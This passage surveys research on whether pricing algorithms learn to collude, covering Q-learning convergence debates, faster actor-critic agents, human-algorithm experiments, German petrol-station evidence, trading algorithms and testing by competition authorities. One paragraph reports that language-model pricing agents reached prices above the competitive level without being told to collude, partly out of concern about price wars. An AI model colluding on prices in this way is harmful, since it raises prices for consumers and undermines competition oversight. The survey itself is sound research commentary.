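den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that Q-learning gives competition authorities no immediate reason for alarm. They studied a version of the 2020 market with only two prices, where they could identify every collusive equilibrium. The agents didn't reach one reliably, and many of the high prices came from policies that weren't collusive equilibria. Some non-collusive policies also produced the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut.

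They also object to how long learning takes. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, convergence took an average of 850,000 periods, which is about 97 years if prices change every hour, or 19 months if they change every minute. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profits after the first 100 periods make up only 0.6% of what the firm is trying to maximise, so it would hardly care about the prices its algorithm eventually reached.

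The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulated firms are committed to the same algorithm, with the same start time, settings and available prices. It also reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested outperformed Q-learning, so a firm would have a reason to switch. If rivals synchronised their software this closely, that would suggest an explicit cartel agreement.

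The results also depend on the number of available prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where firms take turns setting prices, Timo Klein found collusive equilibria when there were few prices, but more price cycles as the number grew. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of prices from 15 to 100 and kept the training time fixed, their price measure fell from 0.64 to 0.24. However, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

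One way to shorten the time algorithms need to learn in the market is to train them in a simulation first. But the experiments with new partners show that an agent may lose most of its advantage when it meets a competitor it didn't train with. Another way is to use a faster algorithm. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, which learns both a policy and estimates of its value, and let the agents choose any price instead of one from a list. The agents could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks with a new price every minute.

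Frick shows much faster convergence, and in 36% of the simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. When punishments didn't support the high prices, the gains from deviating were typically only hundredths of a percent. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning pairs, however, a test of one-period price cuts missed much larger gains from longer plans.

### People, petrol stations and language models

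Laboratory experiments have put people in the same markets as trained algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used a Q-learner trained in advance, because it would have learned too slowly during the experiment. The learner's final policy punished a price cut for one period and then returned to cooperation. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful algorithms in its simplified market learned win-stay, lose-shift, the policy in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. When these algorithms played against people, the results varied widely because people used different strategies. A policy that supports high prices between two algorithms may therefore not support them against a person.

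The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that adopting these tools raised profit margins only where several competing stations used them. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. This is what one would expect if the algorithms were colluding, but the study doesn't show whether the policies had converged, or whether a station would have lost money by undercutting its competitors. Calvano and colleagues point out that field studies generally can't identify the mechanism behind high prices.

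Pricing agents based on language models could avoid the long training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed the prices. The researchers also found evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. This suggests that expected retaliation plays a role, but doesn't establish that the agents would be stable against every profitable deviation. The agents adapted by reading the market's history, not by updating their weights, so the convergence results for Q-learning don't apply to them.

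Financial trading has much shorter periods, so slow learning is less of an obstacle there. Dou et al. (2025) found that trading algorithms can collude in two ways, depending on the market. In some markets they learn something close to a price-trigger strategy, in which traders punish each other when the price moves too far from the level expected under collusion. Dou et al. prove that rational traders couldn't sustain collusion this way in markets with a lot of random trading or highly efficient prices. The algorithms still converge to a collusive outcome in those markets because of a bias in their learning that their own experience keeps confirming.

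*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of this research uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms use it widely for pricing. Competition authorities would therefore learn more by testing the software that firms do use. Calvano and colleagues suggested in 2020 that authorities could demand a suspected algorithm and run it in a simulated version of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. The later findings imply that forcing a price cut wouldn't be a sufficient test, and that investigators would also need to test the algorithm against new competitors and search for the most profitable deviation.
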